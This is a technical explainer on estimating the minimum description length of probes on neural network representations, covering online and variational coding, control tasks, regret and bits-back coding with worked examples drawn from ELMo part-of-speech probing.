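# How the codelength of a probe is estimated: online and variational coding

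## What does a probe's codelength measure that its accuracy does not?

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal states of a neural network to test whether they carry some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. Probes are usually scored by accuracy, the share of unseen examples they label correctly. Minimum description length (MDL) probing instead measures codelength, the number of bits needed to send every label in a dataset to someone who has the network's internal states but not the trained probe. A short codelength means that the labels follow from the internal states by a regularity that a probe can learn easily. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed the method for language models and computed codelength in two ways, online coding and variational coding. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency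 Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) later applied the method to a time series model.

### Representations, probes and accuracy

As a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for every word. These vectors are the model's representations. ELMo, a language model from 2018, has an embedding layer, or layer 0, which produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each word in isolation. The two contextual layers above it produce vectors that also depend on the rest of the sentence.

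To probe ELMo for part of speech, a researcher needs text that people have tagged. Voita and Titov used the Penn Treebank, an English corpus whose training portion has 950,028 tagged words and 45 possible tags. The researcher runs the text through ELMo, whose weights stay frozen, and trains the probe to predict each word's tag *y* from its vector *x*. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights to get one score per tag, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts one or more layers of nonlinear units between the vector and the scores, so it can fit more complicated relations. Either kind of probe outputs a probability distribution *p*(*y*|*x*) over the tags, but its accuracy depends only on whether the correct tag has the highest probability.

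High accuracy shows that a probe can decode the property from the representation, but not that the model relies on the property. To test for reliance, investigators can remove the decodable direction from the vectors and measure the change in the model's behaviour, the kind of experiment that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. Codelength is meant to repair a weakness in the claim about decoding, and like accuracy, it does not show whether the model relies on the property.

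Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves its whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For example, a part-of-speech probe might just memorize that the vector for "walk" goes with the tag "verb" (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). The accuracy of a probe that memorizes each word's tag is weak evidence that the vectors encode the word's role in the sentence.

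Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how accurate a probe can become by memorizing a tag for each word. They drew one random tag for each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary) and assigned it to every occurrence of that word, regardless of context. They drew tags in proportion to how often the real tags occur, so that the control task and the real task have similar label frequencies. Since each draw is independent, one word's control tag gives no information about another's, and the probe has to identify each word and recall its tag. It cannot do better than chance on words that were absent from its training data.

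A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first contextual layer, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on control tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP is far better at memorising. Control tasks are still used, sometimes in altered form. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), working with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, assigns random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning, because position is the shortcut that a probe could exploit there.

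### A case where accuracy points the wrong way

Voita and Titov trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo's embedding layer. It reached 93.7% accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random tags. The higher accuracy on random tags doesn't show that the layer encodes them better than parts of speech, since the experimenters made them up after ELMo was trained.

The likely explanation is that the embedding layer represents words out of context. A control tag depends only on the word, so the vector contains all that the probe needs. Real tags also depend on context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, and a probe that gets the same vector for both must sometimes be wrong. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses the same word to argue against control tasks, on the grounds that each word has a single fixed tag, so the best model only memorises,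 and the task looks little like natural language. That is a fair objection to control tasks as a baseline for linguistics, but it doesn't justify relying on accuracy, which in this case was higher for the memorised list than for the linguistic property.

Selectivity does expose the problem here, because it is negative (−2.6 points). But its value depends heavily on the probe. Hewitt and Liang raised the selectivity of their one-hidden-layer MLP from 4.5 to 16.6 by cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, which lowered accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point. They also found that fewer training examples could make part-of-speech probes more selective. A researcher can therefore get a sensible contrast by shrinking the probe or the dataset, but has to search for the right size. Voita and Titov proposed including the size of the probe, or the amount of data it needs, in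 the score itself.

### The transmission game

Codelength comes from a communication problem in information theory. Alice has the representations *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and their labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, but Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels, without error, in as few bits as she can.

Suppose for the moment that Alice and Bob both hold the same trained probe *p*. For each word, Bob can compute the probabilities that the probe gives to the 45 tags, and so can Alice. They can then agree on a code with short messages for the labels that the probe considers likely and long messages for the rest. A standard result of information theory puts the total length at

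L = −Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) bits,

where the sum runs over all *n* words and *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. If that probability is 0.5, the label costs 1 bit. At 0.9 it costs 0.15 bits, and at 0.01 it costs 6.6.

Alice cannot send 0.15 of a bit, but she can encode many labels together. Ten labels with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which corresponds to 1.5 bits. She can therefore send all ten in 2 bits, whereas ten separate messages would need at least 10. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), whose treatment Voita and Titov follow, notes that this rounding adds at most one bit for the entire dataset. That bit is negligible when there are hundreds of thousands of labels.

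Apart from its unit, the formula is also the cross-entropy loss that people minimise when they train a classifier. Most software uses natural logarithms, and dividing the summed loss by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits. Training a probe in the ordinary way therefore shortens Alice's message.

Even this simple version of the codelength measures how much probability a probe gives the correct tag, which accuracy does not. Suppose two probes each tag nine out of ten words correctly, so both have an accuracy of 90%. The first gives the correct tag a probability of 0.9 on those nine words and 0.05 on the tenth, so its codelength is 9 × 0.152 + 4.32 = 5.7 bits. The second gives the correct tag 0.6 on the nine and 0.3 on the tenth, so its codelength is 9 × 0.737 + 1.74 = 8.4 bits. The second codelength is longer because that probe is less certain on the nine words it gets right, and Alice has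 to send more bits for each of them.

### Why Bob's missing probe costs extra

Confidence still only reflects how well the probe fits the data, so measuring it would not have corrected the comparison on ELMo's embedding layer. On that layer, a probe with enough capacity can memorise the random tag of every word in its training data and give each tag a probability close to 1, so Alice's message for the random tags would shrink to almost nothing. Her message for the real tags would stay longer, because words like "love" have one vector but more than one tag. Comparing message lengths would therefore favour the random tags, as comparing accuracy did.

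The flaw is the assumption that Bob already has the probe. Alice trained it on the labels, which Bob doesn't have, so he can't train it himself. Giving him the probe would give him information about the labels outside the message. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* describes an extreme case, in which someone sees the data and then designs a code that assigns the codeword "1" to the sequence that occurred. The message is one digit long because the code already contains the data. A fair count has to include everything that Alice and Bob did not agree on before Alice looked at the labels.

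The most direct way to include it is a two-part code. Alice first sends the probe's weights, then the labels encoded with the help of that probe, and the codelength is the sum of the two:

L = L(weights) − Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ).

The first term is the model part of the codelength and the second is the data part. A large probe that memorises everything has a tiny data part and a huge model part, while a crude probe has the reverse. A more complex probe lowers the total only if it shortens the data part by more than it lengthens the model part.

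Random tags also take many bits to transmit. If each of 10,000 word types gets a control tag drawn uniformly from 45 possibilities, writing down the assignment takes 10,000 × log₂ 45, or about 55,000 bits. Another code is unlikely to shorten this by much, because there are far fewer short messages than possible assignments. For tosses of a fair coin, Grünwald puts the chance of saving more than 20 bits at below one in a million, whichever code is fixed in advance. So if Bob ends up with all the tags, those 55,000 bits have reached him through the weights or the labels. (Hewitt and Liang's tags were not evenly distributed, which reduces the number of bits per word but doesn't change the argument.) With real parts of speech, a single regularity can cover thousands of words, provided that the representation makes it easy to find. On the embedding layer, where accuracy favoured the random tags,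 Voita and Titov's online codelength was 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones.

The two-part code is impractical, though, if Alice sends the weights as a computer normally stores them, at 32 bits each. Voita and Titov's probe has matrices of 1,024 × 1,000, 1,000 × 1,000 and 1,000 × 45 weights, for a total of about 2.07 million weights, or 66 million bits. Sending the labels without a probe, using a uniform code that treats the 45 tags as equally likely, takes 950,028 × log₂ 45, or 5.2 million bits. The probe alone would therefore take almost 13 times as many bits as the labels it is supposed to compress. Blier and Ollivier make a similar calculation for CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Sending a network with a million parameters takes about 200 times as many bits as sending those labels with the uniform code.

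This problem is smaller for a linear probe, which has some 46,000 weights on the same vectors. Those weights take 1.5 million bits, which is less than the uniform code but still more than eight times the 173,000 bits that the online code needed for both the labels and the probe at the embedding layer. The 1.5 million figure mostly reflects a wasteful way of writing numbers, and it would be the same for real tags and random ones.

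Alice could round the weights, but for the MLP to match the uniform code she would need fewer than 2.5 bits per weight, even before counting the labels. Coarser weights also make worse predictions, so the precision she chooses affects the codelength of both the weights and the labels. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) raises this difficulty about two-part codes for neural networks in general. In the CIFAR10 results that Blier and Ollivier collected, even pruned and compressed weights took more than 80 times as many bits as the uniform code.

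### Two ways to pay for the probe

The variational code still explicitly counts the bits needed to send the weights, but it replaces each exact weight with a probability distribution over values. Alice needs more bits to send a weight the further its distribution is from one that she and Bob agreed on beforehand, so weights that need little precision take few bits.

In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks and never sends the probe's weights. After each block, she and Bob train identical probes on all the labels sent so far, using the same procedure and random seed. Alice uses her probe to encode the next block, and Bob uses his to decode it. The effort of learning adds to the codelength because Alice needs extra bits to encode labels while the probe still predicts them poorly.

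Each method gives an upper bound on an ideal description length, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the labels when given the representations. This ideal is called Kolmogorov complexity, and Grünwald explains that no procedure can find the shortest program for every dataset. The ideal is at most the codelength of the labels under any working code, plus the length of a description of that code. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) makes this explicit for online coding, where one should strictly add the length of a description of the learning procedure. Probing studies omit that term, which does little harm when they compare layers using the same probe and training recipe. A short codelength shows that the probe exploited a regularity, but a long one may come from labels with little structure or from an inefficient code.

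A probe's codelength is the length that a suitable code for the labels would have. Voita and Titov compute it by training probes and adding up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the probes assign to the correct labels. They don't build an encoder or decoder, or send any data. This is normal in the MDL literature, where Grünwald stresses that actual encodings are never the concern.

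## How is the online codelength computed?

To compute an online codelength, a researcher trains the same kind of probe several times on growing portions of the dataset. Each probe predicts the next labels, which it was not trained on, and the researcher adds up the losses.

### The procedure

Alice and Bob first agree on everything that determines how a probe turns out, given its training labels. Voita and Titov list the form of the probe, its random seeds and its learning algorithm. The algorithm covers the optimiser, the learning rate and the rule for when to stop training. Blier and Ollivier require that rule to be explicit, since Bob has to stop at the same moment as Alice. The two also need the examples in the same order and the same block schedule, a list of dataset sizes *t*₁ < *t*₂ < … < *t*_S = *n*. They then proceed as follows:

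1. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels with the uniform code, at log₂ K bits each, because neither of them has a trained probe yet.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on those *t*₁ labels.
3. Alice encodes the labels from *t*₁ + 1 to *t*₂ with her probe, and Bob decodes them with his.
4. Both discard the probe, train a new one from scratch on all *t*₂ labels, and use it for the next block. They repeat this until Bob has all *n* labels.

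The total is

L = *t*₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ *p*ₛ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ),

where *s* runs from 1 to S − 1, *p*ₛ is the probe trained on the first *t*ₛ labels, and *i* runs over the next block, from *t*ₛ + 1 to *t*ₛ₊₁. Anyone who implements this from Blier and Ollivier should follow their algorithm, which starts at *s* = 1. Their printed definition starts the sum at *s* = 0 and would charge for nearly all of the first block twice.

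Voita and Titov train their first probe on 0.1% of the data and double that share until it reaches 3.2%. The remaining sizes are 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50 and 100%. They train ten probes, because the 100% mark is only the end of the final block. On the Penn Treebank, the first block has about 950 labels, or roughly 40 sentences. Encoding those labels takes 950 × log₂ 45 bits, or about 5,200, whichever layer they probe and whether the tags are real or random. That is about 3% of the online codelength for real tags at ELMo's embedding layer and 5% at the first contextual layer. The last block is half the dataset, and the probe that encodes it has trained on the other half.

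The ten training sets add up to almost exactly 100% of the data. If every probe trains for the same number of epochs (passes through its data), training all ten takes about as much computation as training one probe on the full dataset.

Step 4 allows some variation. Yang and colleagues start each network from the weights of the previous one instead of from scratch. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use a single training run and record the loss on each batch just before the model trains on it. Bob can copy either procedure, so both give valid codes. But they are different learning algorithms and can give different codelengths for the same representation, so a comparison between layers needs to use the same procedure for every layer.

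### Two representations with the same final loss

Suppose a dataset has 1,600 labels from four classes, and the schedule is 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The uniform code costs log₂ 4 = 2 bits per label, or 3,200 bits in all. A researcher trains probes on two representations, A and B, and measures their average loss on each new block:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
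|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none (uniform code) | 2.00 | 200 | 2.00 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1.20 | 120 | 1.80 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.80 | 160 | 1.50 | 300 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.50 | 200 | 1.00 | 400 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.35 | 280 | 0.50 | 400 |
| **All 1,600** | | | **960** | | **1,480** |

B takes 520 more bits than A. Its probe needs 800 labels to reach 0.5 bits per label, while A's needs 400. The largest single difference, 200 bits, comes from the block of labels from 401 to 800.

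Suppose the researcher trains one more probe on all 1,600 labels of each representation, and both reach a training loss of 0.25 bits per label. A and B are equally good by this measure, but their online codelengths differ because the online codelength counts the losses of the earlier probes, which were trained on fewer labels.

The table can also be drawn as a learning curve, with the loss on unseen labels plotted against the number of labels already sent. Each block is a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in the block and whose height is their average loss. The first rectangle has a height of log₂ K. The area of each rectangle is the number of bits needed to send its block, so the codelength is the total area of the rectangles. If a probe learns quickly, the loss drops early and the total area is smaller.

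Voita and Titov relate the online code to the area under a learning curve that plots accuracy. The relation is exact only if the curve plots loss in bits against a linear horizontal axis. Learning curves often have a logarithmic axis, which gives every doubling of the data the same width. On such an axis, the block from 101 to 200 looks as wide as the block from 801 to 1,600, although it has an eighth as many labels.

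The codelength also depends on the retraining schedule. If the probe improves steadily with more data, retraining it only a few times gives a longer codelength than retraining it after every label. The number of labels matters too. Whitney et al. (2021), in *Evaluating Representations by the Complexity of Learning Low-Loss Predictors*, treat description length as an integral of the loss over dataset size, and conclude that it measures a property of a dataset of a specified size. A's 960 bits encode 1,600 labels, and encoding more labels would take more bits.

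### The data part and the model part

Voita and Titov split the online codelength into a data part and a model part, even though the code has no separate message for the probe. The data part is the total loss of the probe trained on all the data, computed on those same labels. Alice would need only that many bits to send the labels if Bob had the final probe from the start. The model part is the rest of the codelength.

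In the example, the data part is 1,600 × 0.25 = 400 bits for both representations. The model part is 960 − 400 = 560 bits for A and 1,480 − 400 = 1,080 bits for B, so the codelengths differ only in the model part. On the plot, the model part is the area between the staircase and a horizontal line at 0.25. The first block contributes 100 × (2 − 0.25) = 175 bits to the model part of each representation. The remaining blocks add 385 bits for A and 905 bits for B.

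When Voita and Titov split the codelengths for ELMo this way, the model part was much larger for control tasks than for parts of speech. Voita explains in the blog post *mdl probes* (2020) that a probe can learn the linguistic labels from little data but needs a large dataset to memorise the control tasks' random labels well.

The split between the data part and the model part is less robust than the total. The final probe, trained on the full data, isn't used to encode any labels, so its training loss affects the split but not the total codelength. If the researcher trained B's final probe for longer and its training loss fell to 0.05, the data part would shrink to 80 bits and the model part would grow to 1,400, but the total would still be 1,480. A large model part can therefore mean either that the probe was slow to learn or that the final probe memorised its training labels.

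### Regret

Voita and Titov's model part is the online codelength minus the final network's loss on its training set. Yang and colleagues call this difference regret, the term in coding theory for the extra bits a code uses compared with the model one would have chosen after seeing all the data. The regret of A is 560 bits.

Attributing those bits to the model needs an argument, because Alice uses all of them to encode labels. The informal argument is that Bob ends up with both the labels and the trained probe, so the message must somehow contain both. If we subtract the bits needed to encode the labels given the trained probe, the remainder should be the bits that describe the probe.

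Yang and colleagues prove a version of this. Write R for the regret, θ for the trained weights, X for the inputs and Y for the labels. For a training procedure that is deterministic once the seed is fixed, their result implies

E[R] ≥ H(θ | X).

The right-hand side is the entropy of the weights given the inputs, which is the average number of bits needed to identify the trained weights if you know the inputs, the training procedure and the probability of each set of labels. This can be far fewer than the 66 million bits needed to write out the weights of Voita and Titov's MLP, because training can reach only some settings of the weights, and reaches some of those much more often than others. If training is random even when the data is fixed, the right-hand side becomes the information that the weights carry about the labels.

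The inequality makes regret an upper bound on the description length of the weights, so regret may be larger. This bound holds only on average over datasets, so A's 560 bits, which come from a single dataset, could be fewer than the bits needed to describe that particular probe's weights.

The proof also assumes that someone working backwards from the trained weights could not give the training labels a higher probability than the final model does. For example, representation A's final probe gives the 1,600 labels a joint probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, so the assumption holds only if a person who knew the trained weights, the inputs and the training procedure would still need at least 400 bits to identify the labels. Yang and colleagues say that this cannot be checked directly for realistic networks. They expect the assumption to fail when a model underfits, or when it memorises so strongly that the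 weights almost identify the labels.

That second exception is a problem for probing because control tasks are designed to produce memorisation. An MLP with two million weights may well retain enough information about the random tags to violate the assumption. The model part of the codelength on a control task still measures how slowly the probe learned, but the theorem may not justify interpreting it as the probe's size.

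Yang and colleagues tested regret indirectly by training 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and comparing regret with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. The correlation was 0.92, which supports regret as a measure of how much a network has fitted to its training set, although none of the networks were probes. On CIFAR-100, three of 99 networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on any description length. These three networks were small, had overly strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and had training accuracy below 25%. A negative model part in a probing study would likewise suggest that the final probe had failed to fit its data.

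### Other baselines for the model part

Regret measures the area above the final probe's training loss. Other work uses the same staircase with a different floor.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) ask when a network switches from a simple feature to a complicated one that predicts better. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits with added colour and small watermark cues. To measure how hard one feature is to learn, they shuffled the others so that only that feature was informative, and computed an online codelength. They then split this codelength into an asymptotic loss, the level at which the loss curve flattens out, and an excess loss above that level. They use the excess to estimate the model's description length.

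This has the same formula as regret, but Marty and colleagues measure the floor on unseen data, so a network cannot lower it by memorising its training labels. However, the curve has to flatten before anyone can read off the floor. In the example, B's loss halves from 1.0 to 0.5 at the last step, so it is unclear where it will settle.

They also estimated the description length of a partly trained model by cutting the curve short. If the researcher stops after 400 labels, A's probe has a loss of 0.5, and the area above 0.5 up to that point is 150 + 70 + 60 = 280 bits. B's probe has a loss of 1.0, and the area above 1.0 is 100 + 80 + 100 = 280 bits. The two probes have the same estimated description length, but A's needs half as many bits to encode each new label. Marty and colleagues compared such description lengths with the reduction in bits needed for the labels to predict the dataset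 sizes at which networks would switch features. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes, which is good evidence for the measure, though only on small networks and simple images.

In their study of language model fine-tuning, Donoway and colleagues subtract the final model's loss on a test set, whatever its value, so the curve does not need to be flat. They call the remainder excess description length. They compare it with Whitney et al.'s surplus description length, which subtracts the lowest loss achievable with the chosen kind of model. That lowest loss is usually unknown. The final test loss cannot be below it on average, so the excess is at most the surplus.

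To see how much the floor matters, suppose that both representations would eventually settle at 0.30 bits per label on unseen data. With 1,600 training labels, A's probe is already there and B's is at 0.40. The model parts are then:

| Loss subtracted | Floor for A | Model part of A | Floor for B | Model part of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final probe on its training labels (regret) | 0.25 | 560 | 0.25 | 1,080 |
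| Level where the curve flattens | 0.30 | 480 | 0.30 | 1,000 |
| Final probe on test labels (excess description length) | 0.30 | 480 | 0.40 | 840 |

A has the smaller model part in every row, but B's figure varies by 240 bits with no change to its codelength.

Random labels can make the gap between floors about as large as the codelength itself. Suppose each of the 1,600 labels is drawn independently and uniformly from the four classes. Earlier labels don't help predict later ones, so a probe that gives the four classes roughly equal probability on new labels needs about 2 bits per label, and the codelength is about 3,200 bits. If the last probe memorises all its training labels, its training loss is near zero and the regret is also about 3,200 bits. Memorising doesn't help it predict new labels, so its test loss still can't average below 2 bits per label and the excess description length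 is about zero.

Control tasks fall between these extremes because each word keeps its random tag wherever it occurs. A probe that has memorised the tag of "walk" can use it the next time "walk" occurs, so some of what it memorises transfers. A floor measured on unseen labels is the better choice for estimating how much a probe has learned that helps with new words, but regret needs no data beyond the training set.

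### Units, seeds and the order of the data

Most software gives losses in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and it is easy to convert only part of the sum to bits by mistake. Suppose someone computes the first block as 100 × log₂ 4 = 200 bits and then adds the losses for the other blocks without converting them. For A, those losses total 527 nats, or 760 bits, so the codelength appears to be 727 bits instead of 960. The error depends on how much of the codelength comes from trained probes, so it can also distort comparisons between representations. Software also tends to report the average loss per label, which has to be multiplied by the number of labels in the block.

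Voita and Titov give codelengths in "kbits", which appear to be units of 1,024 bits. The uniform code for their labels takes 5,217,000 bits, and they report that this is 16.87 times as long as their online codelength for control tags at the embedding layer, which is 302 kbits. That ratio is correct if a kbit is 1,024 bits, but it would be 17.28 if a kbit were 1,000. The 2.4% difference doesn't affect their conclusions but could confuse someone trying to reproduce their results.

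A probe's result also depends on its random seed, which fixes the initial weights and any other random choices in training. One agreed seed is enough for a valid code, but a researcher comparing layers should try several. Voita and Titov used five. With seed 0, ELMo's second contextual layer was more accurate than the first (97.48% against 97.38%), but with seed 1 the first was more accurate (97.48% against 97.31%). The layers' codelengths were clearly different for all five seeds.

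Small training sets need the most repeated runs. Marty and colleagues averaged ten runs at sizes up to 500 examples and three runs at larger sizes, drawing a new random subset for each run. The average estimates the expected learning curve. It is not the length of any one message, because Alice would have to send the labels in a single order.

That order matters because it determines which examples the early probes learn from. On the Penn Treebank, the first probe sees about 40 sentences, and it may learn less from 40 sentences in one news story than from 40 drawn from across the corpus. Donoway and colleagues note that random shuffling leaves the expected codelength unchanged but adds variance. They recommend using the same order for every model in a comparison, or averaging over several orders.

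### Development labels

Voita and Titov use a development set, a separate collection of labelled examples, to decide when to stop training. They halve the learning rate after any epoch that does not bring the loss on this set to a new minimum, and they stop after four such epochs in a row. This is common practice for ordinary probes, and the online code uses the same probe and training settings. But Bob does not have the development labels, so he cannot follow this rule, and the codelength does not include the bits needed to send them.

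Sending the development set's 40,117 labels would take about 220,000 bits, because Alice would have to send them before the first probe was trained, when she has only the uniform code. That is more than the entire online codelength of the real tags at any of ELMo's layers.

Alice can make the code decodable with far fewer extra bits. Bob needs the development set only to learn whether the loss reached a new minimum after each epoch. Alice can train her probe first and send him this information at one bit per epoch. If ten probes train for 50 epochs each, this adds 500 bits, about half a percent of the codelength at the first contextual layer. Voita and Titov's totals are therefore close to those of a code that Bob could decode.

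Blier and Ollivier did include such choices in the codelength in one of their experiments. For each block, they chose the number of training epochs, up to 10, that encoded the block best, and added the very few bits needed to send that number. On CIFAR10 this reduced the codelength of a large image network from 45.3 to 34.9 kbits. Most of the excess had come from the early blocks, where the network overfitted its few examples so badly that the uniform code would have been shorter.

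For the same reason, the development set affects how to read the learning curve. The first of Voita and Titov's probes trains on 950 labels, but another 40,117 help decide when training stops. Someone with only 950 labels might get a worse probe, so the curve may understate how much labelled data the task requires. Training for a fixed number of epochs avoids this, and so does using some of the labels already sent as the development set. Bob can follow either rule without an extra message, but the second leaves fewer labels for training, which matters most for the smallest blocks.

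## How is the variational codelength computed?

To compute a variational codelength, a researcher trains a single probe on the whole dataset, with a loss that counts the bits for both the weights and the labels. The method refines the two-part code, in which Alice sends the weights and then the labels. It uses fewer bits by letting the precision vary from weight to weight.

### Weights at a fixed precision

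Alice cannot send a weight exactly, because a real number can have infinitely many digits. In the simplest scheme, she rounds every weight to a multiple of some step ε. She and Bob also agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over weights that they choose before she looks at the labels. The prior gives a step of width ε around the value θ a probability of about α(θ)ε, so sending that value takes −log₂(α(θ)ε) bits. For a probe with *m* weights, Voita and Titov write the codelength as

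L = −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) − Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, θ),

where θ now stands for all the weights together.

Suppose the prior for each weight is N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density at 1 is 0.242, so a weight of 1 takes 5.4 bits if the precision ε is 0.1 and 8.7 bits if ε is 0.01. Even a weight of 0, which has the shortest code, takes 4.6 bits when ε is 0.1. That is nearly twice the 2.5 bits per weight at which Voita and Titov's MLP would match the uniform code.

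Much of this is waste, because every weight has to use the same step size. The probe's predictions may depend on the third decimal of one weight but hardly change if another weight moves by 0.5.

### Replacing each weight by a distribution

In the variational code, training produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight. A large σ means that the weight can vary a lot without doing much harm to the predictions. These normal distributions together make up β, the learned distribution over all the weights. The codelength is

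L = KL(β‖α) − E[Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, θ)],

where E is the average over weights θ drawn from β. KL(β‖α) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) over the same draws. It is the model part of the codelength, and the expected cost of the labels is the data part. Unlike the online code, the variational code therefore has a model part of its own, and nobody needs to work it out by subtraction.

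For a single weight with the prior N(0, 1), the divergence is

KL = −log₂ σ + (σ² + μ² − 1)/(2 ln 2) bits.

A weight with mean 1 takes 3.33 bits to encode if its standard deviation is 0.1 and 6.64 bits if it is 0.01. Each tenfold reduction in standard deviation adds about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10). A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 takes 0 bits because its distribution is the same as the prior.

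A probe with one parameter is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose that it ignores the representation and gives every word a probability θ of being a noun. Alice has ten labels, eight of which are "noun" and two "other". The prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and β is uniform over some narrower range:

| Range of θ under β | Model part (bits) | Data part (bits) | Codelength (bits) |
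|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (same as the prior) | 0.00 | 14.43 | 14.43 |
| 0.50 to 0.95 | 1.15 | 8.05 | 9.20 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 2.32 | 7.38 | 9.70 |
| 0.79 to 0.81 | 5.64 | 7.22 | 12.86 |

Halving the range adds one bit to the model part. The narrowest range predicts the labels best, but it saves only 0.16 bits on the labels compared with the range from 0.70 to 0.90, and it takes 3.32 more bits to specify. The uniform code uses 10 bits for these labels, so two of the four choices of β give a longer codelength than using no probe.

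### How Alice gets her bits back

To encode the labels, Alice needs a definite value of θ, and specifying one to many decimal places takes far more than 3.33 bits. The bits-back argument explains how she can still send a message this short. Blier and Ollivier cite Honkela and Valpola (2004) for this argument and trace the variational approach to neural networks to Hinton and van Camp (1993).

The argument assumes that Alice has a second message for Bob, unrelated to the labels. It might be a compressed photograph, whose bits look random. Alice and Bob also agree to round weights to a very fine step δ. They then proceed as follows:

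1. Alice trains the probe and obtains β.
2. She uses bits of the photograph to pick a value of θ from β. To do this, she runs the decoder of a code designed for β on those bits. Random bits make the decoder produce each value of θ as often as β requires. This uses up −log₂(β(θ)δ) bits of the photograph.
3. She sends θ with a code based on the prior, which takes −log₂(α(θ)δ) bits.
4. She sends the labels with a code based on the probe whose weights are θ.
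5. Bob decodes θ and then the labels. He now has everything that Alice trained on, so he runs the same training procedure and obtains the same β.
6. Since he knows both β and θ, Bob can run Alice's second step backwards and recover the bits of the photograph that she used.

Alice would have had to send those bits anyway, so she can subtract them from the codelength of the labels. This leaves −log₂(α(θ)δ) + log₂(β(θ)δ) = log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) bits, plus the bits needed to encode the labels given θ. The step δ cancels. Averaging over the values of θ that Alice might pick gives the variational codelength.

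For the weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and with δ = 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth), Alice sends 22.054 bits on average to specify θ. Bob recovers 18.725 bits of the photograph, so the net codelength is 3.329 bits. If δ were 2⁻³⁰, Alice would send 10 more bits and Bob would recover 10 more, so the net codelength would stay the same.

Alice gets bits back only if she has something else to send. If every weight of Voita and Titov's MLP had a standard deviation of 0.1, she would need a second message, such as a photograph, of about 39 million bits. Without it, she would have to use the full 22 bits per weight. The online code needs no second message, so it is closer to something Alice and Bob could use in practice. This doesn't affect probing studies, which only calculate codelengths, but it means that a variational codelength is the number of bits sent minus the number Alice gets back,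 not the length of a standalone message.

### The evidence lower bound and the exact Bayesian code

With its sign reversed, the variational codelength is a standard quantity in machine learning, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = E[Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, θ)] − KL(β‖α).

Variational inference methods choose β to maximise this quantity. Training a probe with one of these methods therefore minimises its codelength, and Voita and Titov point out that any of them can be used to compute the codelength.

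The "evidence" is the probability of the labels under a mixture of all possible probes, each weighted by the prior. Write X for all the representations, Y for all the labels and *p*(Y | X, θ) for the probability that the probe with weights θ gives to the whole set of labels. The evidence is

*p*(Y | X) = ∫ *p*(Y | X, θ) α(θ) dθ.

If Alice and Bob could compute this integral, they could encode the labels in −log₂ *p*(Y | X) bits, the exact Bayesian codelength, without sending any weights. The integral is intractable for a neural probe, so researchers either bound it, as the variational code does, or approximate it.

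The gap between the two codelengths follows from the definition of the posterior, the distribution over weights that combines the prior with the evidence from the labels:

π(θ) = α(θ) *p*(Y | X, θ) / *p*(Y | X).

The variational codelength is the average over β of log₂[β(θ) / (α(θ) *p*(Y | X, θ))]. By the definition of π, the denominator equals π(θ) *p*(Y | X). Substituting this gives

L = −log₂ *p*(Y | X) + KL(β‖π).

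A divergence is never negative, so the variational codelength is at least the Bayesian one. The two codelengths are equal only if β is the posterior. For the ten labels in the table, the evidence is 1/495, so the Bayesian codelength is 8.95 bits. The best of the four ranges, from 0.50 to 0.95, gives a variational codelength within 0.25 bits of that.

Blier and Ollivier's equation 4.1 reverses this divergence, giving KL(π‖β). That cannot be right, because in the example the posterior gives some probability to values of θ below 0.50 and above 0.95, where β gives none. KL(π‖β) is therefore infinite, whereas the codelength is 9.20 bits. The error doesn't affect their inequality or their condition for equality, because both divergences are zero only when β and π are the same.

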